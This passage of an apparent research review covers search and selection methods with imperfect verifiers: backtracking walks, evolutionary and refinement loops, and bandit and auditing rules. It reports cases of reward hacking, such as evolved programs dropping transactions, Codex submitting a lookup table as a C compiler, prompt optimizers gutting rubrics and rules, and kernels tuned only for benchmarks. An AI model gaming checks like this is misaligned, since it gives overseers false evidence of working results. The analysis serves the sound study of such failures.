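Accuracy by ordinary measures is not enough for either theorem. Suppose the only valid answer is one particular string of 40 binary digits, and the verifier scores every partial string of up to 20 digits as 0. Its error is never more than about one in a million, because the true chance of reaching the valid answer from any of those partial strings is no higher than that, but it gives the walk no guidance for the first half of the string.

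The exact final reward matters most for blind spots. When it is available, wrongly accepting a partial answer only slows the search; otherwise, the walk settles on whatever the final verifier scores highly. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) draws a related distinction for systems that may answer "I don't know". In these systems, accepting a wrong step can produce a wrong answer, while rejecting a correct step can produce a needless "I don't know".

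Even with a flawed final verifier, the walk exploits errors less than best-of-n does because it samples answers in proportion to their scores rather than picking the highest. If the verifier wrongly gives one answer in a thousand ten times the score of each of the others, the walk returns such an answer about 1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000.

Rohatgi and colleagues' experiments are small. On the three-letter problem with a trained verifier, the walk stayed closer to the ideal distribution than one-way guidance did, and its advantage grew with length. On strings of 32 brackets that had to balance, no setting of a blockwise best-of-n method beat the walk on both accuracy and variety with a similar number of model queries. In another experiment, a language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function. The walk matched the ideal spread of test-case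 lengths better than one-way guidance did, with an error of 70 (standard error 8) against 92 (standard error 7), but two other measures showed no clear difference. Most of these gains required extra computation.

### Revising any part of an answer

VGB can delete only the last token, so to fix an early mistake it must first delete everything that follows. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) removes this restriction by using a generator that starts from a fully masked sequence and can reveal tokens in any order. The walk can mask any position again. The number of steps still grows with the square of the length and the fourth power of the error factor. A variant with "momentum" tends to keep moving in the same direction. It reaches a first complete answer in a number of steps proportional to the length, but the proof requires a nearly exact verifier.

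The table shows success rates with a budget of 16 complete samples. For molecules and DNA, success means a score that only the top 5% of unguided samples should reach.

| Task | Unguided | Best-of-16 | One-way guidance | Walk | Walk with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.9% | 99.3% | 86.9% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Molecules | 3.2% | 41.0% | 39.1% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DNA | 4.1% | 50.0% | 5.8% | 41.1% | 70.5% |
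| Proteins | 8.7% | 73.7% | 15.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |

One-way guidance did worse than best-of-16 on every task, although it may have used less computation. On Sudoku it did worse than no guidance. The Sudoku verifier checks only whether a partial grid has already broken a rule, so it overrates grids that are legal so far but impossible to finish. The plain walk can go back, but it still lost to best-of-16 on three of the four tasks. The version with momentum beat best-of-16 on all four.

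*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) extends the walk to images and robot movements, where the generator gradually removes noise and the walk goes back by adding some again. If the added noise correctly mirrors the noise removed and the final reward is exact, the walk still converges to the right distribution despite errors in the intermediate scores.

They tested this on a two-dimensional problem with a known answer and a badly distorted verifier. The distance from the correct distribution fell from 2.78 after each chain had produced 512 finished samples to 1.07 after 32,768, compared with 1.00 for an exact verifier. More sampling removed most of the error, but it took 64 times as many samples. The one-way methods kept the distortion, and so did a method that went back without the correct weights.

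That delay matters when the budget is small. In a test of planning collision-free paths for several robots, two rival searches did better than Jeon and Tao's method at small budgets. At the largest budget, their method succeeded 84.8% of the time, against 71.2% for the best rival search and 67.6% for best-of-n. The practical versions of their method also take shortcuts that the guarantee does not cover.

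The final reward in such experiments is often a proxy. The DNA score that Jeon and colleagues used is another model's prediction of biological activity, so the walk can match it exactly and still produce DNA that does not work. For images, Jeon and Tao checked the results with a second scorer that the search had not used. At about 65,000 model evaluations, their walk scored higher than one-way guidance on both the score it was optimizing (52.0 versus 45.7) and the held-out one (0.778 versus 0.745).

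## Do refinement loops and evolutionary search drift towards what the verifier wrongly rewards?

A search that can return to earlier answers may leave an overrated one. A refinement loop usually keeps the overrated answer, because each round proposes a revision and accepts it only if it scores higher. Evolutionary search does the same with a population of answers. People use both methods to write programs, improve prompts and find inputs that break a model's safeguards.

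Once an answer containing an exploit has the top score, the loop revises that answer, and most revisions keep the exploit. Suppose each proposal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing an exploit that outscores every honest answer, and feedback does not change that chance. After 200 proposals, a loop and a batch of independent samples are equally likely to have found one (18%), and either would then return it. But if the loop finds it at proposal 100 and nine in ten revisions preserve it, about 90 of the remaining 100 proposals contain it too. The loop has then used half its proposals to revise the exploit, while a batch with one exploit still has 199 honest answers to fall back on.

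So inheritance makes an exploit harder to get rid of, but it does not make the loop find one sooner. The loop finds an exploit sooner only if partial versions of it score higher or the feedback contains clues about what the verifier wrongly rewards. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) adds that the risk of picking an overrated candidate depends on the total number of candidates the verifier scores, so spreading a fixed budget over more generations does not necessarily reduce this risk.

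The search in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) lost a genuine improvement to an exploit. It evolves programs that decide which entries a language model should drop from its memory to stay within a budget. The first exploit was a mutation that left out the command to cut the list of kept entries to the allowed length, which the evaluator never checked. In a longer run, the search found a genuine improvement at iteration 1,073, but dropped it and had kept a second exploit by iteration 1,264.

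### A comparison with independent samples

Studies that compare evolutionary search with independent sampling usually give both the same number of candidates, regardless of how many tokens each candidate uses. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) also compared them using equal numbers of tokens. They ran three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 proposals per run, all using gpt-5-mini. For the independent samples, the same model wrote 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone. They then checked whether the best program from each evolutionary run had completed the whole task.

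| Task | What the scorer wrongly accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | Schedules with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | Plans that deliver nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | Plans that misstate their own price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model | Programs that answer 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
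| Packing circles in a square | Nothing | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem (placing points in a triangle) | Nothing | 0 of 120 |

An earlier paper, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), explains the scheduling exploit. The score rises as the total running time falls, and the validity check does not test whether every transaction is in the schedule. The best complete schedule scored 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 of the 300 transactions and scored 4,973, while AdaEvolve's best left out 297 and scored 21,277. A program can gain by leaving out more and more transactions, and such gradual gains can lead a search to a flaw in the verifier. It is unclear whether AdaEvolve got there gradually or jumped straight to leaving out nearly all of them.

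Before the check for missing transactions was added, AdaEvolve's best score was 5.06 times the best score among the 8,000 independent samples. The samples' best was therefore about 4,200, so presumably none of them contained the extreme exploit. AdaEvolve's lead was just as large when both methods had the same number of tokens, because it found the exploit early. When only complete schedules were allowed, the ratio fell to 1.02.

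The exploit appeared in only three runs, all of them evolutionary, which is too few to show that feedback reaches a blind spot sooner. The three evolutionary methods made 24,000 proposals on this task, three times the number of independent samples. If every candidate had the same chance of introducing the exploit, all three affected runs would be evolutionary 42% of the time. AdaEvolve on its own looks faster, since its score stopped rising after about 40 of the 200 iterations. But EvoX never found the exploit in 8,000 proposals, and picking out the worst of three methods after seeing the results isn't a fair test.

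There is stronger evidence that exploits spread. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 top-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score that exploit produces.

Feedback also helped find valid solutions on some tasks. Each evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample because its prompt included earlier programs. Even at equal token use and after the checks, evolution beat independent sampling by 23% to 28% on the Heilbronn problem, where the scorer had no known flaw. Its lead was 5% or less on the other four tasks. The benefit also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution led by 53% to 59% on planning data transfers.

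### Coding agents and their tests

*SpecBench* has no independent samples. It asks coding agents to build 30 systems, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents can run validation tests, which mostly check one feature at a time, but they never see the held-out tests, which combine features. The gap is the validation pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. An outer loop repeatedly gives the agent an existing codebase to improve, using one of three strategies:

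- **AIDE** grows a tree of codebases and extends the most promising one.
- **Linear** always revises the latest codebase and returns the last one.
- **Autoresearch** also follows a single chain, but keeps the codebase with the best validation score.

Claude Code passed nearly all the validation tests under every strategy, but its gap was 43 to 48 points each time. Codex had its best held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE and did better on the held-out tests with the other two strategies. Overall, strategy mattered less than the model's ability.

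Keeping the top scorer probably doesn't explain Claude Code's results, because the Linear strategy returns its last codebase regardless of score and still had a similar gap. But all three strategies are adaptive, so comparing them can't show what would happen without feedback. To test that, *SpecBench* would need another arm that restarts the agent from scratch each time, with the same total budget, and returns the codebase with the best validation score. This would isolate only the effect of the outer loop, because the agent also runs the validation tests and revises its code within each session.

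As the search went on, the typical gap rose under AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. This also doesn't show that feedback caused the rise, since picking the codebase with the best validation score from a growing batch of independent ones could widen the gap too. A gap can also widen while the held-out score is still rising.

In one case, a search did reject a better program for one that exploited the verifier. Asked to write a C compiler, Codex used an existing compiler to generate the expected outputs for the validation programs and stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table. The result passed 97% of the validation tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the validation tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but AIDE chose the table. Best-of-n would also have chosen the table if both programs had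 been in its batch, so the open question is whether independent sessions would produce such a table as often.

Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every validation test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows could not handle columns from joined tables. This gap need not have come from search exploiting the validation tests, since an agent can easily write such a program on its first attempt.

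Claude Opus 4.6 built another C compiler under human supervision, using a different test suite. Its results give a rough idea of how large the gap can be without search against *SpecBench*'s tests. It passed 97.8% of the validation tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median gap of 55 points for AIDE's compilers. The search may explain the difference, but the supervised compiler also had far more work put into it.

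### From 26.4% to 57.8%

An earlier version of the study, which *SpecBench* includes as an appendix, measures this drift. Three models spent up to 100 steps speeding up 43 pieces of GPU code, known as kernels. Their tree search used only each kernel's speed in isolation as feedback. The researchers then put the kernels into full training programs and counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was faster in isolation but training was not. The reported rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

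The hacking rate could have increased even if later speed-ups were as likely to be genuine as earlier ones. A run counts as hacking only if it achieves a speed-up in isolation, so the rate also rises when more runs achieve one. For example, suppose two thirds of these speed-ups always fail to carry over to training. If the share of runs with a speed-up in isolation grew from 40% to 90%, the hacking rate would grow from 27% to 60%.

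The definition is also broad enough to include harmless failures. If a kernel accounts for 1% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only half a percent, which measurement noise could easily hide. Some failures, though, were real exploits, such as code tuned to a few input sizes.

This version has no independent samples either. Best-of-100 might show a similar rise, because it also has more chances to find a kernel that is faster only in isolation. The figures show that long searches often produce such kernels, but we can't tell from them whether feedback produces them sooner.

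### Prompts that carry an exploit forward

In Wahi's legal system, the preamble raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision. It was part of the model's instructions, so it applied to every later answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a framework paper, contrasts this with refinement in a single conversation, where a misleading explanation may affect only one answer. Best-of-n with a fixed prompt also has to find an exploit again for each question.

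In another of Wahi's cases, a loop was adjusting a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference scores. The optimizer replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software could then no longer read the judge's replies, and it silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. This lowered the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the placeholder. A batch of independent rewrites could have included the same placeholder, and choosing the rewrite with the lowest error would have promoted it too.

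Feedback had a larger effect in the other case. Because of a data error, a contract that lacked required tax clauses was labelled compliant. The model correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge marked the report as a mistake. The loop passed this "failure" to the optimizer, which removed the tax rules from the model's instructions. Without this feedback, the optimizer would have had no particular reason to remove them.

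Prompt loops don't always drift like this. On Wahi's largest suite, with 100 cases and several safeguards, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and by 10.5 on 19 held-out ones, so the loop evidently hadn't just memorized the training cases. But the same judge scored both sets, so the loop could still have learned a trick that fools that judge on any case.

### Essays and a judge that remembers

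An older experiment suggests that a loop can also change how the verifier scores. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays five times. The same model wrote and judged the revisions, using separate prompts. Human annotators and an "offline" copy of the judge scored the essays with the same rubric. The offline copy saw one essay at a time and gave no feedback.

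With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop scored the revised essays much higher than the annotators did. The annotators' scores fell at the last revision, while the judge's stayed high. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and the annotators' scores for its later essays rose.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge share weaknesses, so the revisions move towards essays that both wrongly consider good. The offline judge is evidence against this explanation, because it was the same model and should have shared those weaknesses, yet its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation seems to have come more from what the judge had read earlier in the conversation than from the essays.

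Another result supports this reading. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when author and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, and diverged more when both saw three than when both saw one. When one saw three and the other saw one, the difference was not statistically significant. Best-of-n with a judge that reads each essay separately would avoid this problem, but Pan and colleagues did not include it.

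Other errors do transfer to other judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) examined self-play against judges without reference answers and found that the resulting errors also fooled judges from other model families.

### Loops that fail without exploiting anything

Evolutionary search may not cheat even when it has the chance. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports an audit of 90 evolutionary runs that designed heuristics and scored them on hidden test cases. Of 131 failed evaluations, 120 revealed where the evaluator's files were, but no program used that information. Two runs used error messages to send values back to the model, but none of the values came from the hidden cases. The audit looked for programs that read or reconstructed the hidden cases, so it does not rule out ordinary overfitting to the scores.

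A search can also narrow too soon and miss the best answers, whether those answers are correct or exploit the verifier. Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, gave two methods 320 attempts each at writing GPU kernels for five tasks. One method drew 64 independent attempts per task. The other used its attempts to update the model's weights in one to five steps. The evaluator compiled each kernel, compared its output with a reference and timed it.

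Independent sampling found a correct and faster kernel for all five tasks, and for 18 of 20 in a wider test. The best version of the updated model succeeded in 30.6% of single attempts. These results aren't directly comparable, because independent sampling needed only one success in 64 attempts. A fairer comparison is with the original model, which succeeded in 53.3% of single attempts. The updated model's lower score is puzzling, because the procedure for choosing the best version could have kept the original model.

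Barnes attributes the loss to "over-sharpening", meaning that the updates made the model repeat mediocre kernels that had worked early on, so it stopped producing the unusual ones that ran fastest. In line with this, the correct kernel that the original model was least likely to produce ran faster than the reference 80% of the time, against 50% for the one it was most likely to produce. This comparison covers only ten combinations of task and random seed, so the difference could be due to chance.

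The updated model did worse on the evaluator's own measure, so exploitation can't explain the decline. The experiment used only a few updates, so it is weak evidence of what longer training would do.

### A lineage that hacked less

Feedback can also select against exploits if it comes from a better check. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two loops. In the inner loop, an agent improves code for a task and sees only public scores. The outer loop rewrites the agent itself and keeps a rewrite only if the agent's solutions do better on private data.

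Selecting agents by their scores on private data makes exploits less useful. Suppose one agent raises its public score by 20 points through overfitting, and another raises it by 10 points through real improvements. If the outer loop used public scores, it would keep the first agent. On the private data, most of the first agent's gain disappears, so the outer loop keeps the second and builds the next agent from its code. Over many rounds, this favours agents whose public gains come from real improvements.

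In an eight-day run, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on GPU kernels, a type of task the outer loop had not used. As in the earlier version of *SpecBench*, they put each kernel into full training programs, checking 38 combinations of kernel and program. The hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for the agent accepted at step 47 and 32% for the final one. It was also 39% for a production agent that people had developed over two years.

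These rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases out of 38. The drop from 21 to 12 is about twice its standard error if the cases are independent, but some may share a kernel, which would make the result less certain. The better selection signal reduced hacking in the inner loop, but the final agent still hacked in nearly a third of cases.

Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which rewrites were responsible. The final agent prompts the model with a reminder that private data will decide the score and an instruction to prefer robust solutions, which may have helped. It also works on several strategies instead of always extending the top-scoring solution. A rule meant to penalize lucky scores never changed which solution the agent chose.

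The outer loop could in principle exploit the private grade, since it used that grade to compare 100 agents. The final agent's gains carried over to four outside benchmarks, which suggests that the loop mostly did not. But the two loops were not fully separated. One accepted rewrite patched a private scoring script that crashed on every test case if any one failed. The patch was a sensible repair, but an agent whose code can change the private scoring could presumably also inflate its own grade.

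## What do bandit rules do when the reward itself is wrong?

A search with several prompts, branches or strategies must choose which to try next. In a bandit problem, each option is an *arm*, like one slot machine among several, and each attempt is a *pull* that earns a random reward, here usually the proxy score.

Upper-confidence rules pull the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus that is larger for arms pulled less often. Monte Carlo tree search chooses branches the same way. The best-known rule, UCB1, uses a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of pulls and n is the number of pulls of that arm.

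Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward, draws one value from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Suppose one prompt has succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and another in 1 of 2. If all success rates were equally plausible at the start, Thompson sampling picks the second prompt next about 18% of the time.

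### An arm that scores 0.8 and is worth 0.2

Both rules have guarantees about *regret*, the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm, but these guarantees apply to the observed reward. Suppose an honest arm's average score and true value are both 0.7, while an exploiting arm has an average score of 0.8 and a true value of 0.2.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved in 2002 that, for rewards between 0 and 1, UCB1 pulls an inferior arm at most 8 ln T / Δ² + 4.3 times on average in T pulls, where Δ is the difference between that arm's average reward and the best arm's. Here the honest arm is inferior by proxy score, with Δ = 0.1, so UCB1 pulls it at most about 9,200 times on average in 100,000 pulls, compared with 50,000 under equal allocation. This limits UCB1's expected loss to about 920 points of proxy score, but its expected loss in true quality is at least 45,000 points, compared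 with 25,000 for equal allocation.

The bound is also generous to the honest arm. If each arm's observed average stays at its expected value, UCB1 divides its pulls roughly as follows:

| Total pulls | Pulls of the honest arm | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 880 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 100,000 | 1,700 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

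More pulls make this worse because, like repeated judge calls, they average out noise but not bias. The verifier still overrates the exploiting arm by 0.6, so the rule's estimates converge on the wrong ranking. A more efficient rule pulls the honest arm even less often. With pass/fail scores, the large-sample formula for Thompson sampling predicts that the honest arm gets only about 400 of the 100,000 pulls.

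UCB1 does not find the exploit sooner than equal allocation, though, because it starts by pulling every arm once, so both try the exploiting arm within two pulls. After that, UCB1 repeats the exploit more often, but with K fixed arms, no allocation can make any kind of answer more than K times as common as equal allocation does. This limit does not apply when the search turns good answers into new arms, as tree search does.

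Equal allocation doesn't protect the final choice either. If the system returns the arm with the highest average score, it returns the exploiting arm under either allocation, and picking the single highest-scoring answer can have the same result. Equal allocation helps if the system uses a better check to make the final choice. Suppose one in 5,000 of the honest arm's answers is outstanding. With 50,000 pulls of that arm, the system almost certainly produces at least one outstanding answer, but with 1,700 pulls the chance is only 29%.

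The example depends on the bias reversing the order of the arms. If the exploiting arm had scored 0.6, UCB1 would have chosen it less and less often, and average true quality would have risen towards 0.7. Rare exploits barely change how often such a rule picks an arm. If one in a thousand of an arm's answers gets an undeserved full score, the arm's average rises by less than 0.001.

### What the theory of wrong rewards promises

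If the verifier's average score for each arm is within ε of the arm's true average reward, the top-scoring arm is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The gap reaches 2ε when the top-scoring arm is overrated by ε and the best arm is underrated by ε. This bound is small when ε is small, but it does not shrink with more pulls.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2022) considers an adversary who alters the learner's observed rewards, in problems where the expected reward is a linear function of d known features. Over T rounds with a total alteration of C, the regret is at most of order d√T + dC, ignoring logarithms. A constant error of ε per round gives C = εT, so the average regret per round is at most about d/√T + dε, which approaches dε as T grows. A lower bound of the same form applies to any algorithm that is nearly optimal on unaltered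 rewards.

A rule can also fail when the rewards are correct but its assumptions about them are not. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) studies rules that use a linear formula to predict one arm's reward from the others. Any rule with the optimal guarantee when the formula holds can suffer regret proportional to T if one arm departs from it. The proof starts with about √T arms that all fit the formula. A good rule pulls inferior arms only about √T times in total, so it rarely pulls some of them. If one of those neglected arms is actually the best, the rule will probably never find it, which is the bandit version of wrongful pruning.

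Average regret can still vanish under wrong assumptions if the error for each arm scales with how far that arm falls short of the best, according to *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025). A similar condition on a verifier would require it to judge the best arm correctly and overrate every other arm by less than that arm's shortfall. The exploiting arm in the example breaks this condition because it falls short by 0.5 and the verifier overrates it by 0.6.

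These results mostly assume that the error doesn't depend on the search, but a judge's bias may depend on it. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) measures regret by the unbiased reward while the learner sees only biased feedback. It also describes an earlier model in which the bias depends on how often the learner has pulled an arm and how well that arm has scored. Under such a bias, a lucky early score could lead the learner to pull an arm more often, which could bias later scores further in that arm's favor.

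### When to stop sampling

Another version of the problem has a single source of answers and asks when to stop drawing from it. Economists call it Pandora's box: each box holds an unknown prize, and opening one costs a fee. Cinquin and colleagues apply it to the steps of a mathematical solution. The search draws possible next steps, and the best score so far is m. Another draw costs c and improves the best score by max(0, f − m), where f is the new score. The search should therefore continue as long as

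average of max(0, f − m) > c

The *Gittins index* is the value of m at which the two sides are equal, and the search stops once its best score reaches that value. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left side is (1 − m)²/2. With c = 0.005, the index is 0.9 and the search needs ten draws on average. Cinquin and colleagues don't know the distribution of scores in advance, so they estimate it from the scores drawn so far, updating it after each draw. Their rule did not beat best-of-8 on mathematics.

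The formula counts an undeserved gain in score the same as a real one. Suppose 2% of draws contain a flaw that earns a score of 1, and the scores of the rest are spread evenly as before. The index rises to about 0.92 because the chance of a perfect score makes another draw look more valuable. About 20% of the steps the search accepts are then flawed, although only 2% of draws are.

Best-of-10 uses about the same number of draws and picks a flawed step 18% of the time, so the stopping rule adds little risk. Most of the risk comes from applying the rule at every step. If each of ten steps carries the same risk, 89% of solutions contain at least one flawed step.

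### Spending samples on the questions that need them

*Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2026) treats each question in a set as an arm. Its basic method draws one answer to every open question in each round and closes a question once an answer scores at or above a threshold. It continues until the budget runs out, then returns the highest-scoring answer to each question.

Closing each question once it has a correct answer can save many draws. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly 1%, 2%, and so on up to 100% of the time. Ignoring logarithms, equal allocation needs about 10,000 draws, because every question gets the 100 or so that the hardest one needs. Closing questions as they are solved takes about 520 draws in total. Zuo and Zhu's proof of this advantage assumes that an answer reaches the threshold if and only if it is correct, which rules out blind spots.

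Some of their experiments violate that assumption, so they provide a rare measurement of true quality when a bandit rule relies on a flawed verifier. A process reward model controlled the allocation and picked the final answers, which the researchers compared with the known solutions. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500. A question is "missed" if Llama wrote at least one correct answer but the reward model chose a wrong one. The share of missed questions is calculated here as coverage minus accuracy.

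| Average draws per question | Accuracy, equal | Accuracy, adaptive | Missed, equal | Missed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35.0% | 37.2% | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 40.7% | 43.7% | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 16 | 46.5% | 48.9% | 13.2% | 14.6% |
| 32 | 49.5% | 52.6% | 19.4% | 18.9% |

Adaptive allocation was more accurate than equal allocation at every budget, even when both methods used the same number of tokens. The share of missed questions grew with the budget at about the same rate under both methods. Adaptive allocation was also more accurate at every budget with a weaker reward model and a larger generator.

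The method's design helps explain why the flaws did no extra harm. A threshold of 1.0, the highest possible score, worked slightly better than the others. Once a wrong answer gets that score, no later answer can beat it, so more sampling would not have corrected the result. Stopping early on that question only frees draws for other questions. The risk is that the hard ones among them get more draws, and so more chances to produce an overrated answer.

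The verifier's flaws reduced the benefit. At 16 draws per question, adaptive allocation raised coverage by 10.7 percentage points when it used the known solutions to decide which questions to close, but by only 3.9 points when it used the reward model. The paper's headline gain of 11.1 points on MATH-500 is a gain in coverage, not in the accuracy of returned answers. At 32 draws per question, adaptive allocation with the reward model used an average of 23.1 draws on questions that the generator could solve within 32 attempts, compared with only 6.5 with the known solutions. The reward model evidently gave many correct answers less than full marks.

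Zuo and Zhu also tried rules that choose which open question to work on next. An upper-confidence version favours questions with high average scores, so it could give more draws to questions whose wrong answers score just below the threshold. Another version favours questions whose answers vary most and adds a bonus for those with few draws. It doesn't use the verifier's scores to choose questions. It worked well on a set of very hard questions, where those the model could never solve tended to produce more invalid answers. Zuo and Zhu used known solutions for that test because they considered the reward model less reliable on hard questions. In their 2025 preprint, they left a detailed study of imperfect rewards to future work.

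*What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* gives a process reward model more control, using it to guide which steps to keep in a solution and which finished solution to select. Accuracy rose on several sets of mathematics problems and more than doubled in some cases. But the system also chose reasoning tools and sometimes wrote plans, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from allocation.

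### Wider or deeper

A search over a tree of finished answers can use Thompson sampling to choose between writing a new answer and improving an old one. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) adds an option for a new branch at every point in the tree. The system predicts the next score from each existing branch using the scores already seen there. A new branch has no scores yet, so the system predicts its score from how much the existing branches differ. It then draws one value from each prediction and follows the option with the highest draw. The prediction for a new branch is usually less certain, so it sometimes produces the highest draw even when an existing branch has a better average.

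Misaki and colleagues tested the method on competitive programming problems. They scored programs on public tests during the search and evaluated the selected program on hidden tests. With GPT-4o and up to 128 calls, every version of the method ended with fully correct programs for more problems than repeated sampling or ordinary Monte Carlo tree search did. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed similarly at small budgets, but the new one did better after about 64 calls. It also usually beat repeated sampling on three machine learning competitions, although one version did slightly worse on one of them.

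These experiments also measure true quality, since the search never saw the hidden tests. In them, steering by public tests produced better programs overall. Misaki and colleagues did not report how many selected programs passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones, and without that figure we can't compare exploitation under the two methods. They list the need for a reliable scorer as a limitation.

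### Pairing a cheap score with a costly check

No rule can correct a verifier's bias from the verifier's scores alone. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a language-model judge that scores customer-service systems. In the two-arm example, the arm that scores 0.8 might truly be worth 0.8 or 0.2, and the scores would be the same in both cases. Any rule that uses only the scores will therefore choose the wrong arm at least half the time in one of these cases, however many pulls it makes.

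Statistical corrections have the same problem. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), when a model estimates a judge's bias towards particular items from the judge's own data, the estimate reflects only the model's assumptions. A preference for whichever answer comes first is an exception, because swapping the order of the two answers reveals it.

A few accurate checks can identify the honest arm even when collecting more scores would not. Ao and colleagues give example prices of $0.01 for a judge's score and $0.20 for a human audit. If each audit gives a pass or a fail, 50 random audits of each arm would show a difference in pass rates of about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.09, which is enough to identify the honest arm almost every time. Those 100 audits would cost $20, while the 100,000 misleading scores would cost $1,000.

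The choice of cases to audit can introduce a bias of its own. Suppose half of an arm's answers score low and are right 20% of the time, and the other half score high and are right 80% of the time, so the arm is truly worth 0.5. If reviewers audit half of the low-scoring answers but only a tenth of the high-scoring ones, the audited answers are right just 30% of the time. Ao and colleagues correct for this by choosing audits at random with known probabilities. Each answer contributes

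score + (audit result − score) / probability of an audit

if a reviewer audits it, and just its score otherwise. An answer with a 10% chance of an audit therefore has its correction counted ten times, which makes up for the nine similar answers that nobody checked. On average the result equals the true quality, whatever the judge's bias.

The algorithm repeatedly tries the leading system and its strongest rival, and audits more often where the judge has been less accurate. It stops when the leader's lowest plausible value exceeds every rival's highest plausible value. In a test on classifying customer-support tickets, it found the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of audits by 90%. Every answer must have some chance of being audited, because otherwise a bias in the unaudited cases could go undetected forever.

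With a bad judge, this approach needs more audits, but its results remain valid. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with judges that all scored too high, with judges whose errors had a correlation of about 0.82, and with judges that all failed together on about 8% of cases. The method's statistical guarantee held each time. A good judge reduces the number of audits needed even if its scores are on the wrong scale. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (2026) requires only that the score rise and fall with the true reward. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard adjustment removes 64% of the variance, so about a third as many samples of the true reward are enough. However, estimating the correlation also requires samples of the true reward. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) instead lets a rule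 choose between proxy and true-reward measurements of each arm, with a bound on how far the two can differ.

All these methods compare averages, so they can pick the best prompt or system but can't certify an individual answer. If one answer in a thousand is an exploit and reviewers audit 5% of answers, they find one exploit in every 20,000 answers on average. But choosing the final answer by top score may return an exploit every time.

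*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* avoids this by returning only an answer that has passed the costly check. If the chance of passing at each score were known, the best rule would be to check an answer whenever that chance exceeds a threshold τ, which solves

cost of a check × average of max(0, chance of passing − τ) = τ × cost of an answer

This rule resembles the Pandora's box rule, but it uses an answer's actual chance of passing instead of its score. Suppose generating an answer takes 1 unit and checking it takes 10. If a tenth of answers score high, half of those pass, and low-scoring answers never pass, then τ is 0.25 and a correct answer takes 40 units on average. If a blind spot gives another tenth of answers the same high score even though they never pass, the average rises to 60 units, but the system still returns a correct answer.

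In practice the chances of passing are unknown, so the paper's algorithm draws growing batches of answers and checks the highest-scoring ones first. Its average cost is at most 154 times that of the ideal rule, provided that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. A blind spot among the highest scores can break that condition. Without any assumption linking scores to passing, the algorithm's cost can exceed the ideal by a factor on the order of the cost of a check divided by the cost of an answer.

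In experiments on problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, the algorithm did much better than its guarantee and solved every problem. The best fixed plan with the same average compute succeeded in 74.4% of trials on competition mathematics and 88.0% on programming.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) uses the strong verifier even less by setting two thresholds on the weak verifier's score. The system accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the strong verifier. Fixed thresholds would let blind-spot answers through, since those score high. The paper's algorithm instead adjusts the thresholds online, and it controls the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection without assumptions about the weak verifier. But these rates are averages over many questions, so a search that has found one reliable exploit could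 account for most of the wrong acceptances allowed.

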